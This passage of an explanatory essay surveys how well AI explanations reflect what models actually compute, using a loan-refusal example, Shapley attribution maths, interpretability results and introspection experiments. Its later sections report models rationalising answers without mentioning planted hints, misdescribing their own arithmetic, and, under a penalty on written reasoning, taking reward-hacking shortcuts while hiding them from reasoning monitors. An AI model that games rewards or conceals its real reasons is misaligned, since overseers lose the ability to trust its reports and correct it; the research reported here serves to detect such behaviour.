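Mattioli and colleagues conclude that comparisons across paradigms can be difficult or even meaningless, and borrow the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term "incommensurability" for the problem. For example, Grad-CAM's inventors tested whether its heatmaps covered the object in the picture. For the classifier that mistook snow for a sign of wolves, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the snow would do badly on that test. Before ranking methods, researchers should therefore establish what each is supposed to reveal. But the boundaries between paradigms are not fixed, since Mattioli and colleagues classified each method by the paper that introduced it and accept that researchers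 can later validate it by another paradigm's standards.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that measures of faithfulness share a standard, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but test different interpretations of an explanation. They rewrite eight measures in a common form, which specifies the inputs to compare, the responses that count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. Some of these measures rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a review calls a film "terrible" and "awful", and an explanation highlights only "terrible". That word alone may be enough for a negative classification, so the explanation does well on a measure of whether the highlighted word is sufficient. Deleting it may change nothing, because "awful" remains, so the explanation does badly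 on a measure of whether the word is necessary. If they are right, researchers can compare many methods once they agree on which interpretation to test.

### Two standards for one explanation

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Sidra Naveed and colleagues want a single explanation to meet two standards, which they call model-fit and world-fit. Model-fit requires that people can understand and check how the system decided. World-fit requires that the explanation connect the decision to evidence people can assess. Suppose a program flags a product review as fake, and the explanation given is that the reviewer gives no details of using the product. We could test model-fit by adding such details and seeing whether the program's answer changes. We could test world-fit by reading the review and asking whether fake reviews tend to lack such details.

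Naveed and colleagues call for paired tests of whether an explanation is consistent with the model and whether users can work out why the evidence supports the decision, and contest the decision if it doesn't. Meeting both standards is meant to avoid a choice between faithful explanations that people can't use and usable ones that haven't been checked against the model. Participants strongly preferred the team's explanations to highlighted words, but the team did not measure whether those explanations were faithful.

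The tests must be separate because passing one doesn't ensure passing the other, even for a very accurate model. Oh and Jin (2026) make this argument about science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. The lender's formula could predict defaults perfectly, and a letter could describe it perfectly, even if tenancy were only a proxy. To show that renting itself affects repayment, the lender would need other evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses, but these need outside support before scientists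 should take them seriously.

The two standards also leave out part of the alignment conception. Even if an explanation of the tenancy term fits both the formula and good evidence about defaults, the applicant could still object that it is unfair to judge one tenant by how others behaved.

### Three conflict cases

A single vocabulary can fairly easily describe all three conceptions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes an analyst who interprets evidence about a model ("sense-reading") and gives an account of it ("sense-giving"), which the recipient then interprets. Many explanation methods fit this scheme, but Zhong concedes that a method's fit doesn't show that its explanations are faithful or understood. A harder test of compatibility is whether the three conceptions agree about particular explanations.

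An explanation can describe a model's computation accurately and still mislead its reader. Some programs answer questions by assembling small neural networks, each named after its supposed job. A diagram of the assembly describes the computation precisely, but someone who sees a part called "find" will assume that it finds things. Jacovi and Goldberg report that other researchers called such diagrams unfaithful when a part's behaviour didn't match its name. This conflict is mild, because a defender of the representation conception can count the names as part of the description and agree that they are wrong. Similarly, adding "because you rent" to the lender's letter about the 25 points makes it both more complete and easier to read correctly.

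In Jacovi and Goldberg's film example, the model reacts to the word "Iran" but highlights "disappointed" as its reason. A reader who accepts the highlight will wrongly expect the same classification if the film is about Hawaii. That reader fails Páez's test of understanding, so the communication and representation conceptions both reject the account. The false highlight comes from training the model to imitate highlights chosen by people, who avoid giving "Iran" as a reason because it seems unethical. Pressure to give acceptable reasons can therefore make an explanation less truthful and hide the actual reason, which someone should challenge.

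The lender's argument from prudence may be a good defence of the refusal, but if the tenancy term decided the matter, it is a false answer to "why did you refuse me?" The lender can avoid the conflict by saying which question it is answering, but if it sends only one reason, it must choose between defending the refusal and reporting what caused it. American rules require the reasons in a refusal notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues point out that otherwise a lender could hide discrimination behind a harmless reason.

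### Purpose, a minimum of truth, or one meaning

One response to these conflicts is to choose an explanation by its purpose. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, make this precise by measuring how much an explanation could improve decisions on a specified task. They distinguish the best improvement anyone could achieve with it, the part people could not achieve without it, and the improvement people actually make. But someone has to specify the task, and a lender might choose "reduce complaints". In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, a loan officer uses feature attributions to satisfy regulators and a separate system to explain decisions to applicants. If nobody compares the two, the regulator and the applicant may get different reasons for the same refusal.

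Requiring faithfulness as a minimum would prevent this. The purpose would determine what the lender talks about, but anything it said about the model would have to be true. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build a similar requirement into the meaning of "because". In their theory, "the house burned down because it had a thatched roof" is true only if the roof was a cause of the fire. They measure how good an explanation is by how much hearing it increases the reward the listener can expect from their choices. If a drought also contributed to the fire, a neighbour deciding whether to replace a thatched roof gains more from hearing about the roof. Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker wants only to help, which may not be true of a lender.

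A minimum standard of truth doesn't determine which true reasons an explanation should give. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values assigns 2 points each to the credit history and the credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender's figure for credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. The lender therefore needs both a purpose, to decide what counts as a main reason, and the model, to check whether a stated reason is true. The minimum standard also doesn't apply to a justification that makes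 no claim about the model, unless the lender labels it as such a claim.

Others would reserve the word "explanation" for one conception. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Harding and colleagues quote as an opponent, thinks philosophers should look past how scientists communicate to the explanatory facts, and study communication only as an astronomer studies atmospheric distortion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is stricter about ordinary-language descriptions of a model's internal activity, and counts a plausible one as an explanation only if an independent check could refute it. A rule like this would stop a lender from calling a pleasing story an explanation. But the lender could then meet a demand for an "explanation" by printing the formula, and the applicant would have to use other words to ask for help understanding it and for a defence of the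 tenancy term.

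## Mathematical limits on what an explanation can establish

Even if everyone used "explanation" only for true descriptions of a model, the lender could still choose among many true descriptions of the same refusal. Several mathematical results show how wide that choice is and what people can safely infer from the description they receive.

### Shapley values and the choice of comparison

The Shapley value is the best-known rule for dividing a score among a model's inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a model, we start from a reference case, change its inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and record how much the score changes each time. These changes can depend on the order, so we average each input's change over every possible order.

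Suppose there are n inputs, and let v(S) be the score when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

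Take as the reference an owner with the same income as our applicant and no missed payments, who scores 65. Income is the same for both, so it gets 0, and only two orders matter:

| Order of changes | Missed payment | Tenancy |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 65 to 50: −15 | 50 to 40: −10 |
| Tenancy first | 65 to 40: −25 | 65 to 65: 0 |
| Average | −20 | −5 |

Other references give other results, even if they all have the applicant's income:

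| Reference | Reference's score | Missed payments | Tenancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, none missed | 65 | −20 | −5 |
| Owner, one missed | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| Tenant, none missed | 65 | −25 | 0 |
| Tenant, two missed | 15 | +25 | 0 |

Every row is correct. In the last row, the applicant's payment record earns them 25 points because the reference applicant's is worse. The lender's formula contains no reference applicant, so whoever produces the explanation has to choose one. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, averages over many references, such as the people in the training data, but someone still has to choose them. If half of them matched the reference applicant in the first row and half matched the one in the second, SHAP would assign −10 to the missed payment and −7.5 to tenancy.

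An attribution is therefore complete only if it states the reference used. On the communication conception, the natural reference is whoever the applicant has in mind as a comparison. On the alignment conception, the choice of reference can determine whether an objection is considered, because a lender that wanted to hide the role of tenancy could compare every tenant with other tenants and truthfully report an attribution of 0 for tenancy.

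Integrated gradients gives the same numbers in all four rows. This agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are correct, since both methods start from the same reference and have to divide up the same difference in score. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, warn that several methods can agree and all be wrong, and that usually nobody has a correct explanation to check them against. They would first ask whether each method gives consistent results across similar cases.

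### Three ways to approval

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of dividing points, but someone still has to choose among the three that would get our applicant the loan: no missed payment, owning a home, or an income of 53,000. The formula doesn't rank them. Choosing the "nearest" one requires a way to compare 8,000 of income with a house, which the applicant's situation might provide. Nobody can undo a missed payment, and earning more may be easier than buying a home, so the income counterfactual is probably the best advice. The home ownership counterfactual is poor advice for most people, but it shows the most about how the lender treats tenants. Whether it gives the applicant grounds for a challenge is partly a legal question.

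### Why an attribution doesn't show what a change would do

An applicant who learns that income contributed 45 points may conclude that earning more would help. That is true of the lender's formula, but the attribution doesn't show it. Imagine that the lender might be using either of two formulas, which differ only in how they treat income:

| Formula | Points for income | At 45,000 | At 53,000 | Applicant's score at 53,000 |
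|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 per thousand | 45 | 53 | 48 (approval) |
| Peaked | 2 per thousand up to 30,000, then 1 off for each further thousand | 45 | 37 | 32 (refusal) |

If the reference has no income, the Shapley value of our applicant's income is 45 under both formulas, even though earning more would help the applicant under the first and hurt them under the second. A sensible lender wouldn't write the second formula by hand, but a large network can learn a curve with such bends from data.

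Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the references. It is linear if, when the inputs don't interact, each input's attribution depends only on its own part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

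The theorem assumes that the question concerns a range of values around the applicant's own, and that some references lie outside this range. It also assumes that the model could be any of a rich class, which includes models that behave in a given way inside the range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but simple weighted sums don't.

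Under these assumptions, we can pick any behaviour near the applicant and any number as the attribution, and some model in the class will have both. This is because the attribution depends partly on how the model behaves near the references, far from the applicant. We can change the model's behaviour there to produce the number we picked without changing its behaviour near the applicant.

Now suppose that someone has to judge from the attribution alone whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's own. Sensitivity is their chance of recognising a falling score, and specificity is their chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model that is hardest for them. The theorem states that

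specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the attribution gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The same limit applies when testing whether a model reacts to an input at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a complex model doesn't use tenancy just because tenancy has an attribution of 0.

This result covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the awkward models aren't rare. They proved that, for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval, and used attributions to predict the effects of small changes to the inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every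 test. Methods that use only the neighbourhood of a case, such as LIME or plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data but not on images.

The way out they recommend is to run the model again with different inputs. Suppose we want to detect whether changing an input within a range of width δ can move the output by at least ε, and we know that the output never changes faster than some rate L. With n random queries, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

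1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries are enough for a 92 per cent chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten pixels would take about 20,000 queries.

A counterfactual is itself a query, so the theorem doesn't undermine it, but it establishes the model's output at only one point. Under the peaked formula, "with an income of 37,000 you would have passed" is true, but an income of 25,000 would not be enough.

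*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests attributing to groups of inputs instead of single inputs. It proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while attributions to whole groups can succeed. In the loan example, giving −25 to the missed payment and tenancy together would avoid having to split the points between them, but it would still require a reference.

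### Thousands of mechanisms in a tiny network

Attributions and counterfactuals describe how outputs depend on inputs. Supporters of the representation conception hope to find something more definite inside the model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether looking inside leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either holds. Like Programs A and B for the loan, these methods give the same outputs by different steps.

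Researchers look for the steps of an algorithm inside a network in two ways. Some first find a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, and then work out what its units do. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that behave like its steps. To test a match, they run the network on two inputs, copy the activity of the chosen units from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

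The network was so small that Méloux and colleagues could try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. With the other approach, they tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. In total, they found more than 45,000 explanations, most of which are incompatible with one another.

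As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to a point. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out. These are all toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear with size should show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

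### When any algorithm fits

The test of copying activity from one run to another rests on a theory that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Under this theory, an algorithm counts as a description of a network if some map translates the network's activity into the algorithm's steps, so that intervening on either has the same effect as the matching intervention on the other. The hope is to rule out explanations that have nothing to do with the model's internal workings.

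Whether it does so depends on which maps researchers allow. Many use linear maps, which combine the activity of units by weighted sums. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, on five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts.
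- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right outputs.

The loan programs show how this can happen. Program B never calculates Program A's running total of 50. But if it keeps the income and the missed payments in memory, a flexible enough map can calculate 50 from them. Program B will then seem to contain the total, and the explanation will wrongly describe the map's arithmetic as the program's.

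Sutter and colleagues showed that this can also happen in practice, even without the last assumption. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Flexible maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm to untrained models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that a model uses the algorithm unless the map is restricted in some way.

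Two other findings by Sutter and colleagues suggest where to look for a limit. Linear maps fitted well only once the model had learned the task, and even the flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the maps' training data. They conclude that an explanation should carry over to new cases, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

### Is there only one ur-explanation?

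Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless hold that each network has a unique ur-explanation. They argue that otherwise the success of the network, and of an explanation that predicts its activity layer by layer, would be a miracle.

Neither kind of success rules out a second explanation that does equally well. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make identical predictions but describe the world in terms of different basic entities. The miracle argument supports the claim that a successful explanation is roughly true. To show that it is the only correct one, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would need a further premise, which they don't supply.

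The mathematical results don't refute them either, because the two rest on different assumptions. Explanatory faithfulness requires a match at every layer, while a circuit for XOR only has to produce the right final outputs. The stricter standard would probably eliminate many of the 85 circuits, since removing some units usually changes the activity of others.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue from the success of networks that generalise to new data. Apart from some random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and the network is trained on all of them, so its success is poor evidence that it has captured any general structure. The maps that failed on new names suggest that requiring generalisation would eliminate more candidates, though it might still leave several.

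A deeper difference is that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the structures to be in the network before anyone decides how to describe them. Yet they accept that researchers can't find these structures without some prior theory. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into distinct features. Anyone who uses it assumes that the network encodes features linearly and that few of them are active at once. Without assumptions like these, any algorithm could be made to fit the network, so the ur-explanation is at best unique relative to them.

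Having several explanations of one model may not matter much for repairs. If two explanations predict the same effect for every edit an engineer might make, they support the same repairs. If their predictions differ for some edit, the engineer can try it, just as changing the 15 to 12 reveals whether the lender runs Program A or Program B. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position of this kind, in which an explanation only has to support prediction and control. A researcher who wants to say how the network "really" works needs more than prediction and control. On the communication conception, several good explanations of one model are to be expected, because different people need different ones.

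On the alignment conception, the danger is that a lender will pick the mechanism that sounds best. The loan formula is equivalent to

score = 20 + income − 25m + 10m(1 − r)

Here everyone loses 25 points for a missed payment and owners get 10 of them back. Describing this as leniency towards owners sounds kinder than describing it as a penalty for tenants, but the scores are the same. The applicant's objection is also the same, because it concerns how the lender treats people rather than the order in which a program adds and subtracts points.

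*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation without first interpreting either, and demonstrates it on toy models and trained language models. The algorithm could help researchers judge whether an explanation of one model also applies to another, but it would not identify which of several rival explanations the two models share.

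### What an explanation is worth to a decision-maker

If many explanations fit a model, one way to choose among them is by their usefulness. Guo and colleagues give a formula for this. Let s be the fact that a decision-maker doesn't know, a the action they choose, and u(a, s) how good the result is. Someone who receives a signal V, such as an explanation, and reasons perfectly can expect

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

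For each value the signal V might take, a decision-maker chooses the action with the best expected result, and R(V) is the average of those results. R(∅) is the best expected result with no signal. An explanation Z by itself is worth R(Z) − R(∅).

Suppose our applicant thinks the steady and peaked formulas are equally likely. They can take on extra work, raise their income to 53,000 and apply again, which is worth 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. Or they can borrow from a more expensive lender, which is worth 0.6. With no explanation, applying again is worth 0.5 on average, so they borrow elsewhere and R(∅) = 0.6. Learning that income contributed 45 points doesn't change their choice, because it is true under both formulas, so the attribution is worth 0. If the lender tells them whether 53,000 would be enough, they can apply again if it is and borrow elsewhere if it isn't. This gives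 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the lender's answer is worth 0.2.

In one case, Guo and colleagues analyze a doctor's decision about whether to do a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. A perfect reasoner who used all the information about each patient would gain about 0.12 over one who treated every patient alike, an improvement of roughly a quarter. The explanations alone were worth much less, although explanations that showed similar past cases were worth more than LIME or SHAP. Most of the possible gain would therefore come from better use of the patient's own data.

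Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfect reasoner who already has the data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. A program calculates the explanation from them, so the explanation can't contain more information about the patient. Explanations help doctors because no doctor can extract everything from an X-ray unaided. This supports the communication conception's emphasis on the particular listener.

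The proof doesn't apply to our applicant, who wants to know about the lender's formula rather than about a patient. Many formulas would refuse someone who rents and has the applicant's income and payment record. The explanation "A missed payment counts for more because you rent" rules out most of those formulas, so it would be informative even to a perfect reasoner.

However, usefulness can't replace truth as a requirement for an explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Highlighting words chosen by LIME raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by about 7.

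The value of an explanation also depends on a utility function that someone has to supply. Suppose no other lender will take our applicant, so the alternative is worth 0 instead of 0.6. The applicant will then take on the extra work whatever they hear, so under the formula, knowing whether 53,000 would be enough has no value to them. They may still badly want to know that, and why renting counts against them. No theorem can settle how much weight their wish to understand deserves, or whether the lender should penalise tenants at all.

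## Experiments that compare explanations with what models do

Mathematical results show how explanations can go wrong, but not how often the ones people use do. To measure that, researchers have to compare an explanation with something they know independently about the model. They know little about the inside of a large network, so many first create a fact to check the explanation against, by scrambling the network, planting a reason for an answer, or altering the network's internal activity.

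### Heatmaps of a scrambled network

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that explain image classifiers with heatmaps. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and made new heatmaps as they went. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depended on that learning should change. Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a method known for its crisp pictures, barely did. They still outlined the object, much as an edge detector does without any training.

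In 2020 Leon Sixt and colleagues showed mathematically that several related methods fail in this way because they lose information about the later layers as they work backwards through the network. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the test's results depend partly on the task. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative noise easily passes the test. They also showed that strong activity in the early layers tends to keep its influence when only the later layers are random, so there is a limit to how much even a good heatmap should change. The test can expose a method that ignores the weights, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

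### Planted hints

Language models can explain themselves in words. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. They planted hints in questions and, when the model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. In similar experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023, models generally rationalised their answers without mentioning the bias the researchers had built into the prompt.

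Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess applications, and somebody adds the note "I'd turn this one down" to our applicant's file. The model's recommendation changes from approval to refusal, but its written reasoning discusses only income. Even if all the statements about income are true, a reader would wrongly conclude that the note made no difference.

This design is useful because the experimenters know one real influence on the answer, having put it there themselves. But it can only catch omissions of that influence, and a model that mentions the hint may still leave out something else. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that the test works only on models that follow hints, which capable models do less and less. They quote Anthropic's admission in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the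 faithfulness of reasoning.

### A sum done one way and described another

Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's account of how it reached an answer with its internal steps. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced which of its features affected which others on a given prompt, and checked the result by altering the same features in the original model. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites this work as evidence that models can misdescribe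 how they calculate.

The schoolbook account justifies the answer well, since anyone can check it, and a child would learn more from it than from the model's real procedure. But it appears to be false as a description of the model's steps. An engineer who relied on it to fix the model's addition errors would look for a carrying step that the researchers did not find.

They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a fraction of the model's computation. The uncaptured part could include a carrying step, and another set of steps might fit the same evidence, as happened in the tiny XOR networks. Still, the alterations make it likely that both paths contribute to the answer, and neither appears in the model's account.

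### Whether these statements are explanations at all

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that when someone asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts text that would satisfy the request. Sarkar contrasts this text with "mechanismal" explanations, which draw on facts about the model's structure, training data or processing. If the second run has no access to such facts about the first, it can't reflect them, accurately or otherwise. Sarkar calls the text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside the output it is supposed to explain, and thinks that even "rationalisation" suggests too much reflection.

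People can come to harm by mistaking a model's justification of its answer for an explanation of how it produced that answer. Two lawyers in New York filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases that it named. Sarkar proposes that software should say that it can't explain its own behaviour and then give arguments for and against its answer. Those arguments may help people think critically even if they reveal nothing about the model.

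Sarkar's distinction concerns where a statement comes from, which doesn't settle whether it is true. LIME and SHAP, which are among the examples of mechanismal explanations, can still mislead people about a model. The claim that models have no access to their earlier processing is also too strong, because a language model writes each new word using internal activity it computed for earlier words in the conversation. Experiments are needed to test whether it can use that activity to report on itself.

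### Reports of injected concepts

Lindsey puts a known concept into a model's internal activity and asks the model about it. The pattern for capital letters, for example, is the activity that a text in capitals produces minus the activity that a control text produces. Lindsey told several Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts", added such patterns to their activity, and asked whether they detected any. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. They reported the injection before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

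In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. In its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the reply, the model described the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from earlier internal activity, which counts against Sarkar's premise.

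These results are narrow. Models usually failed to detect the concept, and when they did detect it, they often added details about their experience that nobody could verify. Lindsey sets four conditions for a report of an internal state: it must be accurate, depend causally on the state, do so without the model reading the state off its own output, and come from an internal representation of the state itself. A model that says "I am thinking about love" because an injected pattern makes the word "love" more likely would not meet the fourth condition. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet it.

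*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the mechanisms behind such reports, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Across 500 concepts, the model detected injections at modest rates with no false alarms. Some internal features respond to the injected pattern and suppress others that produce "no" by default. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The ability comes from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Before that training, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one.

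Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest a simpler reading, that the models may detect only that something is unusual. Lindsey's design can't separate this from detecting altered activity, because both conditions hold on exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B, which had done well on the original task, often labelled these as injections too. When the researchers gave it a separate option for manipulation by prompt, it performed near chance. Qwen 3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

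Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own hidden activity. In one study with three possible labels, Gemma 3 27B had predicted them with 48 per cent accuracy for one measure and 42 per cent for another. A simple classifier given only two names from the input, and no information about the model's processing, reached 57 and 50 per cent. Success on such tasks therefore doesn't show that a model has inspected itself.

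Later results are mixed. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes a model's hidden activity while keeping the visible text fixed, and finds a causal link from the activity to the model's reports. It favours the view that the model processes information about its own state before it answers. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026), researchers injected a state of pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could decode it from the activity and train the model to name it without error. Without that training, however, the model's reports of pain exceeded those in matched controls only once, by 2.2 percentage points.

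Even the favourable findings are of little help to our applicant. A model that can detect a foreign pattern in its activity may still be unable to say why it recommended a refusal. And since models fail to report most injections, we should not treat a model's failure to mention an influence as evidence that there was none.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne and colleagues ask for something more modest, that an explanation help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected answers with explanations. Five other models then predicted how the first would answer about a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without seeing its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

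(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right about the model's decisions for 80 of 100 similar loan applicants without an explanation and 86 with one, the explanation has raised accuracy by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a score of 30 per cent.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, every model's explanations helped. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, equivalent to accuracy gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so some of the shortfall from 100 per cent is unavoidable. Repeated runs of two models put their best possible scores at 78 and 91 per cent, but both scored about 35 per cent.

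A sensible explanation from any source might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the scores were 35.9 per cent with its own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from another family. The difference is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, though explanations from models without this knowledge still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

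Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It cited a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed. Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average score of 6 per cent compared with 43 per cent on a diabetes dataset. If that holds more widely, models' explanations are least informative for the decisions whose underlying values people most want to debate.

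In a stricter test, researchers ask a model to edit an input so that its own answer would change, then run the model on the edited input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that the share of edits that work rises by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. The two tests measure different things, because a successful edit shows what the model does on one input, while a useful explanation has to cover several.

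These figures are averages over ordinary questions, where a model has no evident incentive to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would stay informative if the model had such an incentive.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google came across such an incentive by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

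Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

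The penalty is the likely cause of the drop, although the evidence comes from one small run. In a comparable run, in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the wording stayed roughly constant. This makes it less likely that the model wrote less about the trick just because it had learned it well.

The norm behind the penalty was good, since models shouldn't cheat, but a model can satisfy a penalty on its reasoning by changing what it writes, which may be easier than changing what it does. Similarly, if a lender disciplined staff for mentioning tenancy in refusal letters, the letters would stop mentioning it, but the formula would still take 10 points from our applicant. The applicant would be worse off, because they would no longer have the fact they needed to challenge the decision. The model that learned from people's highlights not to cite the word "Iran" had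 the same fault on a smaller scale.

A related effect may occur in models' reports about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that assistants learn in training to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the researchers suppressed the pattern of activity associated with refusals, Gemma's detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training had apparently made both true and false reports rarer.

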